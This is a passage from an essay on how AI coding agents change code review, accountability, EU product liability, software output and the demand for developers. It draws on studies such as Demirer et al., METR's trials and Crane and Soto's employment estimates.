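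Reviewers also have more to review. Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026), in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, followed two widely used open-source projects for running AI models. One of them, vLLM, merged an average of 38 pull requests a month between February and September 2023, and 797 a month between January 2025 and June 2026. The typical pull request stayed small, and the average number of comments on each one rose from 0.87 to 3.63. The other project changed similarly. So more pull requests don't have to mean less discussion of each one, at least in projects that attract hundreds of contributors. However, the comment count leaves out comments on particular lines of code, which are closer to real reviewing, and includes some comments by bots. Li and colleagues also couldn't tell how many of the changes AI had written.

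A business with a fixed number of reviewers has a harder problem. Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, models it with a formula. Suppose agents make *r* changes a week, each change relies on *k* facts about the project, and each fact is out of date with probability *s*. If the facts go out of date independently, a change relies on at least one outdated fact with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ. If people review a fraction *ρ* of the changes, and notice the problem with probability *d* when they do, the number of affected changes that get past them each week is

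*r* × [1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ] × (1 − *ρd*).

Suppose *s* = 5%, *k* = 5, *d* = 80%, and the reviewers can handle 20 changes a week. If the agents make 20 changes a week, about 4.5 rely on something outdated, and 0.9 of those get past review. If the agents make 100, the reviewers can read only a fifth of them, and about 19 changes with this problem get through. Output rises fivefold, and undetected problems rise about twentyfold. An automatic check that ran on all 100 changes and caught 90% of the problems would miss only about 2.3.

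These numbers are illustrative, and an outdated fact doesn't always cause a mistake. A reviewer could also do better than the formula suggests by reading the most dangerous fifth of the changes instead of a random fifth. Gholinejad has released a tool that performs such checks but hasn't measured its effect. The formula still shows why a more capable agent doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the agent relies on a record that the shop accepts returns for 30 days, but the owner has since extended this to 60, better coding skills won't help.

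### Why repeated approval fails

Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, has a more basic objection to relying on human approval. In June 2026 he told The Register (*Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*) that having a person approve what an AI system does "isn't necessarily the gold standard", and that people accept it because they are used to the ways humans fail. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) adds his argument that someone who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions will do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly" a poor one.

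Brandwine calls the cause *normalization of deviance*. People skip a step, nothing bad happens, and skipping it becomes normal. He compares it to hospital staff who gradually stop responding to alarms because most are false. Suppose the shop's owner has to approve 200 agent actions a day, and one in 2,000 is harmful. A harmful action will appear on average once every ten days, and by then the owner may be approving actions without looking.

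The comparison with alarms fits the approval of hundreds of small actions better than the review of one important pull request, which takes more thought. Reviewers who regularly find mistakes also have a reason to stay alert. But as agents improve, reviewers will find fewer mistakes, so their attention may weaken just as the remaining mistakes become harder to spot. Hembree points out that Amazon also has a commercial reason to dislike approval steps, because they slow down the agents its customers pay for.

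Brandwine would replace approval at each step with what he calls "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the logs show which person it acted for. It has narrow permissions, and automatic guardrails limit what it can do. If a script that Brandwine's agent writes causes an outage, he considers himself responsible, whether or not he approved the script. Under this arrangement, machines do most of the checking, but a person still answers for the result.

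### Amazon's own rules

In March 2026, after four serious incidents on its shopping website in one week, Amazon planned to require more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes, among other safeguards (Fortune, 2026). One of the incidents kept customers from checking out or seeing prices for about six hours. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the website's infrastructure, wrote that the company would also add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the site (Roytburg, 2026). An early version of an internal document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but this was removed before the meeting that discussed them.

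Amazon says that reports of new approval requirements are false, that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If Amazon's account is right, a person could already have stopped the mistake but didn't. Requiring a senior engineer's approval might have helped if that engineer knew the wiki was wrong. Keeping the wiki up to date would have helped more reliably, and so would limiting how much damage one engineer's mistake could do. Amazon describes the lack of such a limit as the real cause.

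In October, Amazon published a memo about its revised role guideline for software engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. In it, Terkowitz (2026) says it is best to judge engineers by long-term outcomes for customers, the business and their teams. He calls measures such as the number of tokens used or changes made deeply flawed, but adds that they currently correlate well with the results that matter. Judging engineers by long-term outcomes fits an older norm at the company, "you build it, you own it" (All Things Distributed, *A return to two-pizza culture*, 2026).

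Judging engineers by outcomes lets them decide how much code to read, but they may not feel free to choose. Neely (2026) points out in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* that the same memo recommends watching the tenth percentile of AI adoption to find teams that aren't embracing the tools. The memo also tells engineers who find that AI doesn't help with their work to document why, and calls that result "a finding, not a failing". Neely asks whether those engineers will still end up in the percentile being watched. An engineer who reads every line may produce fewer changes this quarter and prevent an outage next year, but the company can count only the changes.

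### Tests and reviews by other models

Tests are the most common substitute for reading code. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed thought that nobody would need to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the test cases and those cases completely captured what the designers wanted. This is reasonable, but the second condition is hard to meet, because an agent that misunderstands the three-for-two offer may build the same mistake into its tests.

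A second model can look for problems that the tests don't cover. When Sun and colleagues asked agents whether code they had just written contained bugs, the agents identified about 70% of the known flaws, so even this simple review is useful. The usual objection is that models share blind spots because they learn from similar data in similar ways. If two reviewing models each miss 30% of flaws, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 9%. But if neither model can detect 20% of the flaws, and only their remaining misses are independent, both will miss about 21%. Adding more models with the same blind spots cannot reduce this below 20%.

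There is evidence that AI models share some blind spots and differ in others. In SLR-Eval, all 23 agents missed the same 35.6% of the points experts had raised about design proposals. In one of the migrations Hong and colleagues tested, four models made the same mistake with a site's web addresses. But Wu and colleagues found that six models between them solved far more security tasks than the best one did alone.

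People have shared blind spots too. In an experiment published in 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of the same program. They ran the versions on a million inputs and found that several failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent. Some parts of a problem are hard for almost everyone. A human reviewer is therefore most useful for catching what models tend to miss, and adds little by repeating checks that models do well.

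A reviewing model is also more likely to find something new if it has different information. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their outputs agreed. Both would be wrong if the prompt left out gift cards. A reviewer could catch the omission if it received the shop's refund policy and last year's customer complaints, and didn't see the first agent's explanation of its work. Supplying such documents is also the best answer to Goedecke's objection that a second agent has as little information about the company as the first, though it works only for knowledge that somebody has written down.

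### What a proof can guarantee

Tests and reviews can miss cases. A formal proof is a mathematical argument, which a computer can check, that a program meets a specification for every input. For example, the shop's refund function has a rule that it pays an amount *r* only if *r* ≤ *p* − *q*, where *p* is what the customer paid and *q* is what the shop has already refunded. The aim is to prove that the shop never refunds more than the customer paid.

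1. At first the shop has refunded nothing, so *q* = 0 and the total is no more than *p*.
2. Suppose the total is still no more than *p* after some number of refunds. The next refund brings it to *q* + *r*.
3. Because *r* ≤ *p* − *q*, the new total is at most *q* + (*p* − *q*) = *p*.
4. The total therefore stays within *p* after any number of refunds.

Nobody has to read the function to rely on the proof, as long as the proof checker works and the proof is about the code that runs. But the proof assumes the program finishes recording one refund before it checks the next, so it doesn't cover two requests that arrive at once.

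*Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes a new tool from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, for finding timing bugs of this sort. The tool combines language models with *automated reasoning*, which uses mathematical logic to prove or disprove claims about how a system behaves. AWS tried it on 22 popular open-source projects and found more than 800 bugs. Timing bugs are hard to find because events can happen in so many orders. When three machines use a method called Paxos to agree on a value, a single round can happen in over 90,000 orders, even without lost or repeated messages. Brooker thinks human developers and leading AI models can't consider all these orders, but mathematical tools can handle them well.

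The bug count is impressive, but it doesn't measure how many bugs remain. AWS also has an interest in the result, since it is starting to offer the tool to customers. But people had used these programs widely without finding the bugs, which suggests that human reading was never a very good way to find them. People are probably already worse at this part of verification than the best combination of models and mathematics.

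Almost everybody agrees that a program shouldn't lose data because two things happened at once, so nobody at a particular company has to specify that for the tool. But the shop does have to specify how its three-for-two offer affects refunds. Suppose a customer takes three £40 pans, pays £80 and returns one. The rule *r* ≤ *p* − *q* allows a refund of £40. But the customer still has two pans, which would have cost £80 without the offer, so the owner may have intended to refund nothing. If so, the shop loses £40 on every such return, even though the program satisfies its specification and the proof is correct.

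An agent could suggest a better rule and prove that the code follows it. It could also show the owner what happens in this example and ask if that is right. A proof can't replace the owner's answer, because it can show that the code meets the specification but not that the specification matches what the owner wants.

Gholinejad argues that people should check the decisions and agreements that code must respect, because these are far shorter than the code and change less often. The owner could read one page of refund rules with examples, but not 5,000 lines of code. But people may not read the rules carefully either, as Agarwal and colleagues found with specifications. Written rules also go out of date. Gholinejad examined 452 of the most popular public code projects, about half of which had a file of instructions for agents. In the typical file that named locations in the project, between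 9.5% and 22% of those locations no longer existed or had never existed.

### Who pays under European law

Changes in European law are separating checking code more clearly from answering for it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that companies place on the market after that date.

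Suppose the kitchenware shop sells an electric cooker under its own brand, and an agent wrote the code that turns off the heat. If the code fails and the cooker burns down a customer's kitchen, the customer has to prove that the cooker was defective, that the damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. If the technical details make proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, or its link to the fire, once the customer shows that it is likely. The shop counts as a manufacturer because its name is on the cooker, and it can't avoid liability with a disclaimer. After paying the customer, it may try to recover the money from its supplier.

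A customer's claim does not depend on whether a person read the code. A manufacturer can sometimes defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence. It does not cover a defect that was missed because nobody had time to read the code. The defence may become harder to use as AI improves, because a court could ask whether a widely available model would have found the flaw.

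The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or claims by companies. If the refund button pays a customer £400 instead of £40, the shop must rely on its contract with whoever supplied the button. If the shop's own agent wrote it, the shop will probably bear the loss. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

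The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law from 2024, sets security rules for hardware and software that companies sell and that can connect to other devices or networks. It would cover the cooker if a phone app controlled it, but probably not the shop's own website. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to assess security risks, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and fix new ones throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

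Neither law requires a person to read code. Both make companies responsible and mostly let them decide how to check their products. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect human oversight to become a strict legal duty for engineering organisations, citing the EU's AI Act. But the act's oversight rules apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, and an agent that writes ordinary business software is probably not one of them. AIhub reports that meaningful enforcement of the act has slipped to 2027–2028 and that the EU has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive.

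### Can competition reduce accountability to a signature?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that societies can keep people accountable for software even if AI becomes technically able to do all the work. The two EU laws show that societies can assign responsibility this way. It is less clear whether an accountable person will still exercise any judgement.

Competition gives companies a reason to let engineers approve code they haven't read. Suppose one software company has engineers read every change and a rival has them approve changes unread. The rival delivers sooner and charges less. If customers can't tell the difference, the first company will lose business until it does the same. Both will still name an engineer as responsible, but that engineer won't have the time or information to refuse a change. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, because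 they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over. According to Hembree, IBM similarly criticizes human approval steps as "liability laundering".

Liability can make reading code worthwhile, because a company then has to pay for the damage its software causes. Suppose reading a change costs £50, and one unread change in 1,000 causes £20,000 of damage. The expected damage is £20 per change, so even a company that pays for all of it saves money by not reading. If the damage would be £200,000, the expected loss is £200 per change, and reading is worthwhile if it prevents more than a quarter of the failures. But if an automatic check prevents just as many for £1, the company should use that instead. Liability therefore gives companies a reason to verify their software well, but to employ human readers only where people catch things that cheaper methods miss.

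The objection is largely right about reading, since competition will probably remove human review wherever it adds little. But it is largely wrong about accountability. Competition can't easily remove the duty to compensate a customer whose kitchen has burned down, because every company that sells cookers in the EU has that duty, wherever it is based. Governments could weaken the duty to attract business, and the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive shows that they don't always choose more accountability. But that would be a political decision, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's point.

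A signature can also matter more than the objection allows. Since 2002, chief executives of US-listed companies have had to certify their financial reports, though none of them checks every invoice. The risk of punishment gives them a reason to pay for accountants, internal controls and audits. An engineer who signs for unread code could likewise insist on good tests, independent reviews and a way to reverse the release. The Purdue professor did roughly this, and had the power to change any part of the system in response to a failure. Davis and colleagues predict that the same failures will recur where engineers can only request small fixes. A signature therefore achieves little if the engineer can't delay a release or demand a new check.

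People who want accountability to involve judgement should therefore look at who has that power. A law or contract could require that whoever signs can stop a release, sees the evidence from the checks and doesn't lose pay for using that authority. Even then, people would have much less to do than if they read the code. Gholinejad thinks that people should keep this authority as agents become more capable, but that using it should take less effort. If it does, one person may be able to answer for software that once needed a whole team to check. At the kitchenware shop, that person could be the owner, who would read a page of refund rules, look at a few worked examples and decide how much the agent can pay out in a day before it has to stop.

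## When code becomes cheap, how much more software is released?

If the kitchenware shop's owner has to approve the rules for every new feature and try some examples, the shop may release only two features a week, even if an agent can write twenty. Economists call the slow stage a *weak link*. When a product needs several tasks, and more of one can't make up for less of another, the task that hasn't improved limits the output. The economist Michael Kremer made the idea famous in 1993 with a paper named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

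Even if agents cut coding time to nothing, developers would get the full benefit only if they spent the saved time on the rest of the job. If they used it to produce more code instead, the amount of finished software might rise by less.

### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tested the weak-link idea on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. The study combined public records of the developers' work with Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools, and compared three generations of tools. *Autocomplete* suggests code as a developer types. *Interactive agents* write and edit files while the developer supervises. *Autonomous agents* work on a task on their own and submit the result as a pull request.

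The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who never did and who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. They chose the earlier date because many non-adopters were probably using AI privately in the year of adoption. They measured how much each adopter's weekly output changed and subtracted the change in the matching developer's output. The figures below are for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting was over. A *commit* is a saved set of related changes to the code.

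| Increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | about 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | about 30% |

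A typical adopter of an interactive agent changed more than eight times as many lines of code as before, but published only a fifth more releases. There is no release figure for autonomous agents because they can't publish releases themselves.

People may adopt a new tool just when they are about to be busy, which would make its effect look larger than it is. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Developers who subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid account, showed no lasting increase in commits. Among those who started using Docker, a tool for packaging programs, commits rose 23%, though Docker itself may have caused some of that increase. Busy periods therefore probably explain only a small part of the 109% increase for interactive agents.

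Total output must have risen by less than the averages suggest. The averages give a hobbyist who makes one commit a week the same weight as a professional who makes fifty, and AI helped the less active developers most. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter.

The release figures also cover only people who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption. This excludes most of the sample, including anyone who released a program for the first time because an agent made it possible. The 20% increase also varied by tool. Claude Code's adopters published 29% more releases, while the increases for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero, perhaps because different sorts of people chose each tool.

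Finally, the data covers public projects and ends in March 2026. It leaves out software that companies build for their own use, such as the code for a refund button or a bank's interest calculation.

### How a weak link limits output

To estimate how strongly the human stages limit output, Demirer and colleagues used a standard formula from economics, the constant-elasticity production function. For a single stage, it can be written as

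*y* = [*αx*^ρ + (1 − *α*)*e*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here *y* is the output of the stage, *x* is the code that reaches it, *e* is the work people do on that code, such as reviewing it and fitting it into the project, and *α* is the weight of the code. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is 0, extra code is useless without extra work, just as extra pans are useless without extra lids. If σ is well above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

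Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ is about 0.25, which makes the exponent ρ equal to −3. As an illustration, suppose code and human work have equal weights and both start at 1. If code output rises by a factor of *A* and human work stays the same, final output becomes

*y* = [½*A*⁻³ + ½]^(−1/3).

Doubling the code makes *A*⁻³ equal to 1/8, so the bracket is 0.5625 and output rises to 1.21. With ten times as much code, the bracket is 0.5005 and output is 1.26. With unlimited code, the bracket is 0.5 and output is still 1.26. The first doubling therefore brings most of the possible gain from extra code.

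The result is very different if the human stage improves too:

| Code output | Human stage | Final output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | unchanged | 1.21 times |
| 10 times | unchanged | 1.26 times |
| unlimited | unchanged | 1.26 times |
| unlimited | 2 times | 2.52 times |
| 10 times | 10 times | 10 times |

The ceiling doubles if better tools let people review and release twice as much, and it disappears if agents take over the human stage entirely, so that this stage can grow as fast as the code. The estimate therefore describes how developers worked when the researchers observed them, not a permanent limit on what AI can add.

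The estimate is also rough. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised. It has five of these stages in a row, from files to releases. They used the same two parameters for every stage and chose their values to fit the five results for autocomplete. Those results come from people who adopted GitHub's Copilot in 2022, when it offered only autocomplete. The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. With equal weights, it is 26% when σ is 0.25, 100% at 0.5 and 700% at 0.75.

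With the values fitted to autocomplete, the model predicts that even unlimited code would raise releases by just under 9.5%, because each of the five stages reduces the gain. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, more than the model would allow if they only wrote code. They also increased the number of files, commits and pull requests by much more than the model predicts, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents help directly with some of the later stages.

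Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates a higher elasticity (σ) using Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half their time and that they now divide their time sensibly. If σ were as low as 0.3, they would have moved almost all their time to the tasks that were holding them up, leaving 3.5% for coding. To produce eight times as much code in that time, they would have to write it 114 times as fast. Kwa finds this implausible and concludes that σ is at least 0.5 and that coding agents have probably more than doubled what each researcher achieves, though others at METR disagree.

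This argument's weak point is its assumption that people write extra code only when it is worth their time. The GitHub developers with interactive agents also produced about eight times as many lines, yet published only 20% more releases. But Kwa's model lets people move their time from coding to whatever is holding up the work, a possibility Demirer and colleagues leave out for simplicity. A company that did this would get more from the same agents.

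### More apps, but no more use of them

Software is worth little unless someone uses it, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where people get apps and other programs. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. New Android apps in the Google Play store fell for years to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed little change.

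The analytics firm Sensor Tower has similar estimates for Apple, of about 600,000 new apps in 2025 and about 560,000 in the first half of 2026 (Sellers 2026, *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*). The second figure is double that of a year earlier, but downloads rose by only 2% (Mendes 2026, *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*).

Demirer and colleagues found the same gap. They totalled the use of each month's new apps over their first three months, measured by ratings in Apple's store and downloads in the Google and Chrome stores. The totals didn't rise. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads grew from 18% to 31%.

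They conclude that the extra apps can't have benefited consumers much, either by attracting large audiences or by suiting small ones better. The claim about large audiences is convincing, but the one about small audiences goes a little too far. If the number of new iPhone apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings still rises by a third. Most people never rate an app, so one with nine ratings may have hundreds of contented users. The stores also leave out most personal tools, however useful, such as the page that adds up last month's refunds for the shop's manager.

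### Why releases rise so much less than code

A shortage of human effort in the later stages would explain these results, but so would several other causes, and these explanations lead to different predictions.

The gap may exist because companies have not reorganised yet. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer blames workflows from before AI. He suggests making teams smaller and moving people to the work at the end of the process, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software. If the kitchenware shop employed two programmers and one tester, it might do better with one programmer and two testers. On this view, releases should catch up somewhat as companies reorganise, even if models stop improving. Releases rose gradually after people adopted interactive agents, while lines of code jumped at once, which fits this explanation. But the study followed people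 for only 30 weeks, which is too short to tell how far releases would have risen.

Some teams that build their work around agents do release very often. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examined the projects behind five coding agents and found that OpenCode published 18 releases a week and Codex 12.4. VS Code, Microsoft's popular code editor, published 0.8. The agent projects are young and compete fiercely, so they have unusual reasons to hurry. Many of their releases were also tiny. OpenCode published about 39 rounds of small fixes for each more substantial version.

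This points to a second explanation, that developers may not want to release more often. Suppose the kitchenware shop's website relies on a free program that formats receipts. The shop doesn't want eight new versions a month, because somebody has to check that each one works. A considerate maintainer would put more improvements into the same number of releases, and the count wouldn't reflect the gain. The count can also overstate what users receive, since a release that only repairs the previous one counts as much as any other. The number of releases is therefore not a very good measure, though it is better than lines of code.

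The third possibility is that much of the extra code isn't worth releasing. Agents often use more lines than a person would for the same function. In METR's early trial of AI tools, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa adds that people at METR now generate a lot of code they would never have written by hand, such as code for a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other. Some of the extra code may also be faulty. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports that the success rate of builds, the automatic runs that assemble and test a program, has fallen to 70.8%, the lowest in five years.

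Wordy code can explain much of the difference between the increases in lines of code and pull requests, but it can't explain why interactive agents increased pull requests by 65% and releases by only 20%. Some of the extra pull requests may be for unimportant features, and Demirer and colleagues can't measure quality well enough to rule this out. The app store data is also ambiguous, since new apps may go unused because they are poor or because people can't find them among so many others.

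These explanations have different remedies. If good code is waiting for people to review it, the automatic checks that some companies already use should raise output considerably. If the code is of little value, faster checking will mostly release more software that nobody needs. In that case human judgement is still the scarce input, but it is needed at the start of the process, to decide what to build, rather than at the end. More than one explanation is probably true, and current data can't show how much each contributes.

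### What trials of developers have found

Randomised trials avoid some of these problems, because the researchers decide when developers can use AI. The best known is METR's from early 2025, in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on tasks from their own projects. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Those tasks took 19% longer than the others, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

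That slowdown is out of date, since it was measured with tools from early 2025. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer agents and 57 developers. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for developers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, although neither result clearly differs from zero.

METR thinks the real gain was larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers too. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks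 where the developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. That is some evidence that the missing tasks would have raised the average, but the reanalysis couldn't include them.

METR has since tried other methods. METR (2026) estimated from records of agent sessions that, in January 2026, seven of its technical staff finished the tasks they gave to Claude Code between 1.5 and 13 times as fast. The researcher who did the analysis treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the real gain. People give agents the work that agents do quickly, including some they wouldn't otherwise have done. A programmer at the kitchenware shop might build a sales dashboard twenty times as fast with an agent, but the dashboard adds little if nobody looks at it.

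METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking separately about the speed and the value of their work with AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers judged their speed in 2025, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

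The newest trial compares two AI models, so no participant had to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. This is a large gain from one change of model, but the result can be measured by timing the program, and nobody had to decide whether the task was worth doing, persuade a colleague to accept the result or release it to customers.

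### Evidence on delivered work

According to *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026), most studies measure how productively individuals write code, not how well organisations deliver software. One exception is the annual study by DORA, a research programme that tracks how often organisations release changes, how long the changes take to reach users and how often they fail. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that DORA's 2025 study found that organisations that used AI more tended to deliver more changes, but that their software was less stable. This doesn't prove that AI caused either effect, but it suggests that some of the additional releases repair earlier ones.

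The strongest evidence against a low ceiling comes from Anthropic, which has put AI into almost every part of its work. METR's November study found that the pace of progress there had roughly doubled, based on 11 weeks of work with internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the doubling applies to well-defined tasks and that METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that is right, AI has raised the pace by roughly 80%, far more than the 26% limit in the worked example. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

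These estimates are uncertain and range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis. The low end would fit under the 26% limit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Anthropic can also measure much of its progress by testing its models on tasks with clear answers. Most software companies lack this advantage, and the kitchenware shop has no such test for a new feature.

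Work without clear answers still needs people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the two strongest available to the public, tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Until models do, a person has to finish or correct such work, and the number of people who can do that will continue to limit how much of it an organisation delivers.

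## Has demand for developers fallen?

If the number of people who can finish and correct AI's work limits production, employers should want more of them. US employers have slowed their hiring of developers, especially beginners, but have not dismissed developers in large numbers.

Employment is only indirect evidence about the need for judgement. A company may keep developers it no longer needs, because dismissing people is expensive or because nobody has reorganised the work. It may also cut its team and rely more on the people who stay. Suppose the kitchenware shop buys its software from an agency with ten developers, where two decide how the software should work and eight write code to their designs. If AI agents replace the eight, employment falls by 80%, but the agency needs as much human judgement as before.

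### How many developers are there?

The United States had about 1.7 million software developers in 2025, with median pay of $135,980, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. Their number rose by about 10% between May 2022 and May 2025, according to Voss (2026) in *AI has torched the market for junior programmers*. In the last year of that period, the number of developers grew by 2%, but the number of "computer programmers", who mostly write code to other people's specifications, fell by 16%. The number of data scientists grew by 12% and the number of systems analysts by 4.4%.

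Voss concludes that AI is replacing people who write code to others' specifications, while jobs that involve judging what code should exist are growing. The decline in programmers fits this well. But the number of testers also fell by 6.5%, even though Narayanan and Kapoor include checking software in the work they expect to resist automation. Some of the changes may also reflect employers giving the same job a new title. Each official figure pools three years of surveys, so it is hard to tell in which year a change happened.

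The number of developers might have grown faster without AI. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a Federal Reserve paper, tries to estimate how much faster. It defines "coders" as people in occupations where programming is an important skill, a group of about 5.7 million Americans that includes web developers, database administrators and some scientists. The number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by about 1% a year afterwards.

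Some of this slowdown happened because the industries that employ coders stopped growing so fast. To remove that effect, Crane and Soto built a baseline in which coders remain a constant share of each industry's workforce. For example, if banks employ 2% more people, the baseline assumes that they employ 2% more coders. Compared with this baseline, coders' growth was still about 3 percentage points a year lower after ChatGPT than before. Over three years, that comes to

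5.735 million × (1 − 0.97³) ≈ 500,000 jobs.

Crane and Soto warn against concluding that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs. Many of the people affected will have found other work, perhaps in jobs that have different titles but still use their programming skills. Companies may also have hired less because they expected AI to save labour, whether or not it had done so yet.

It is also uncertain how much of the slowdown AI caused. The gap widened mainly from the middle of 2024, when coding tools were improving quickly, and the occupations least exposed to AI show no consistent slowdown. But a 2022 tax change stopped US companies from immediately deducting research costs, which usually include developers' salaries. Crane and Soto found a similar slowdown in industries that employ few coders, where the tax change should matter less. The result is more sensitive to who counts as a coder. When they made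 the group about a quarter larger or smaller, around half of their estimates lost statistical significance, though nearly all still pointed to a slowdown. They found no break in coders' average pay.

### Fewer beginners

The strongest sign of falling demand is among young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP, which serves about one in six American workers, to compare people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, including software development, with people of the same age in less exposed ones. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the first group and grew by about 10% in the second. The first group is therefore about 19% smaller than if it had kept pace with the second (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced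 workers show no comparable gap.

This gap arose mostly because companies hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025), whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, also found "slower hiring rather than increased separations". This makes sense because dismissals cost money and damage morale, while a company that waits a few years can shrink by not replacing people who leave.

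Voss used an earlier release of the ADP data to look at developers alone. The number aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 19% from its peak in late 2022, the same as the figure for all exposed occupations. Every age group over 30 had grown, including a 14% increase among developers aged 41 to 49. Young developers are only about 8% of the workforce, so a 19% fall among them lowers the total by about 1.5%, and Voss estimates that the total still rose by 4.4%. Total employment can therefore grow while beginners struggle to find work. But age is only a rough measure of experience, and some of the growth among older developers probably comes from people hired during the pandemic boom who have since moved into an older age group.

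AI is not the only possible cause. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that AI models could do very little in 2022, when the decline began. Interest rates were rising then, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology companies and computer occupations. This is good evidence against the idea that a slump in technology alone is hurting young workers. However, the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is larger in their data than in national surveys. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

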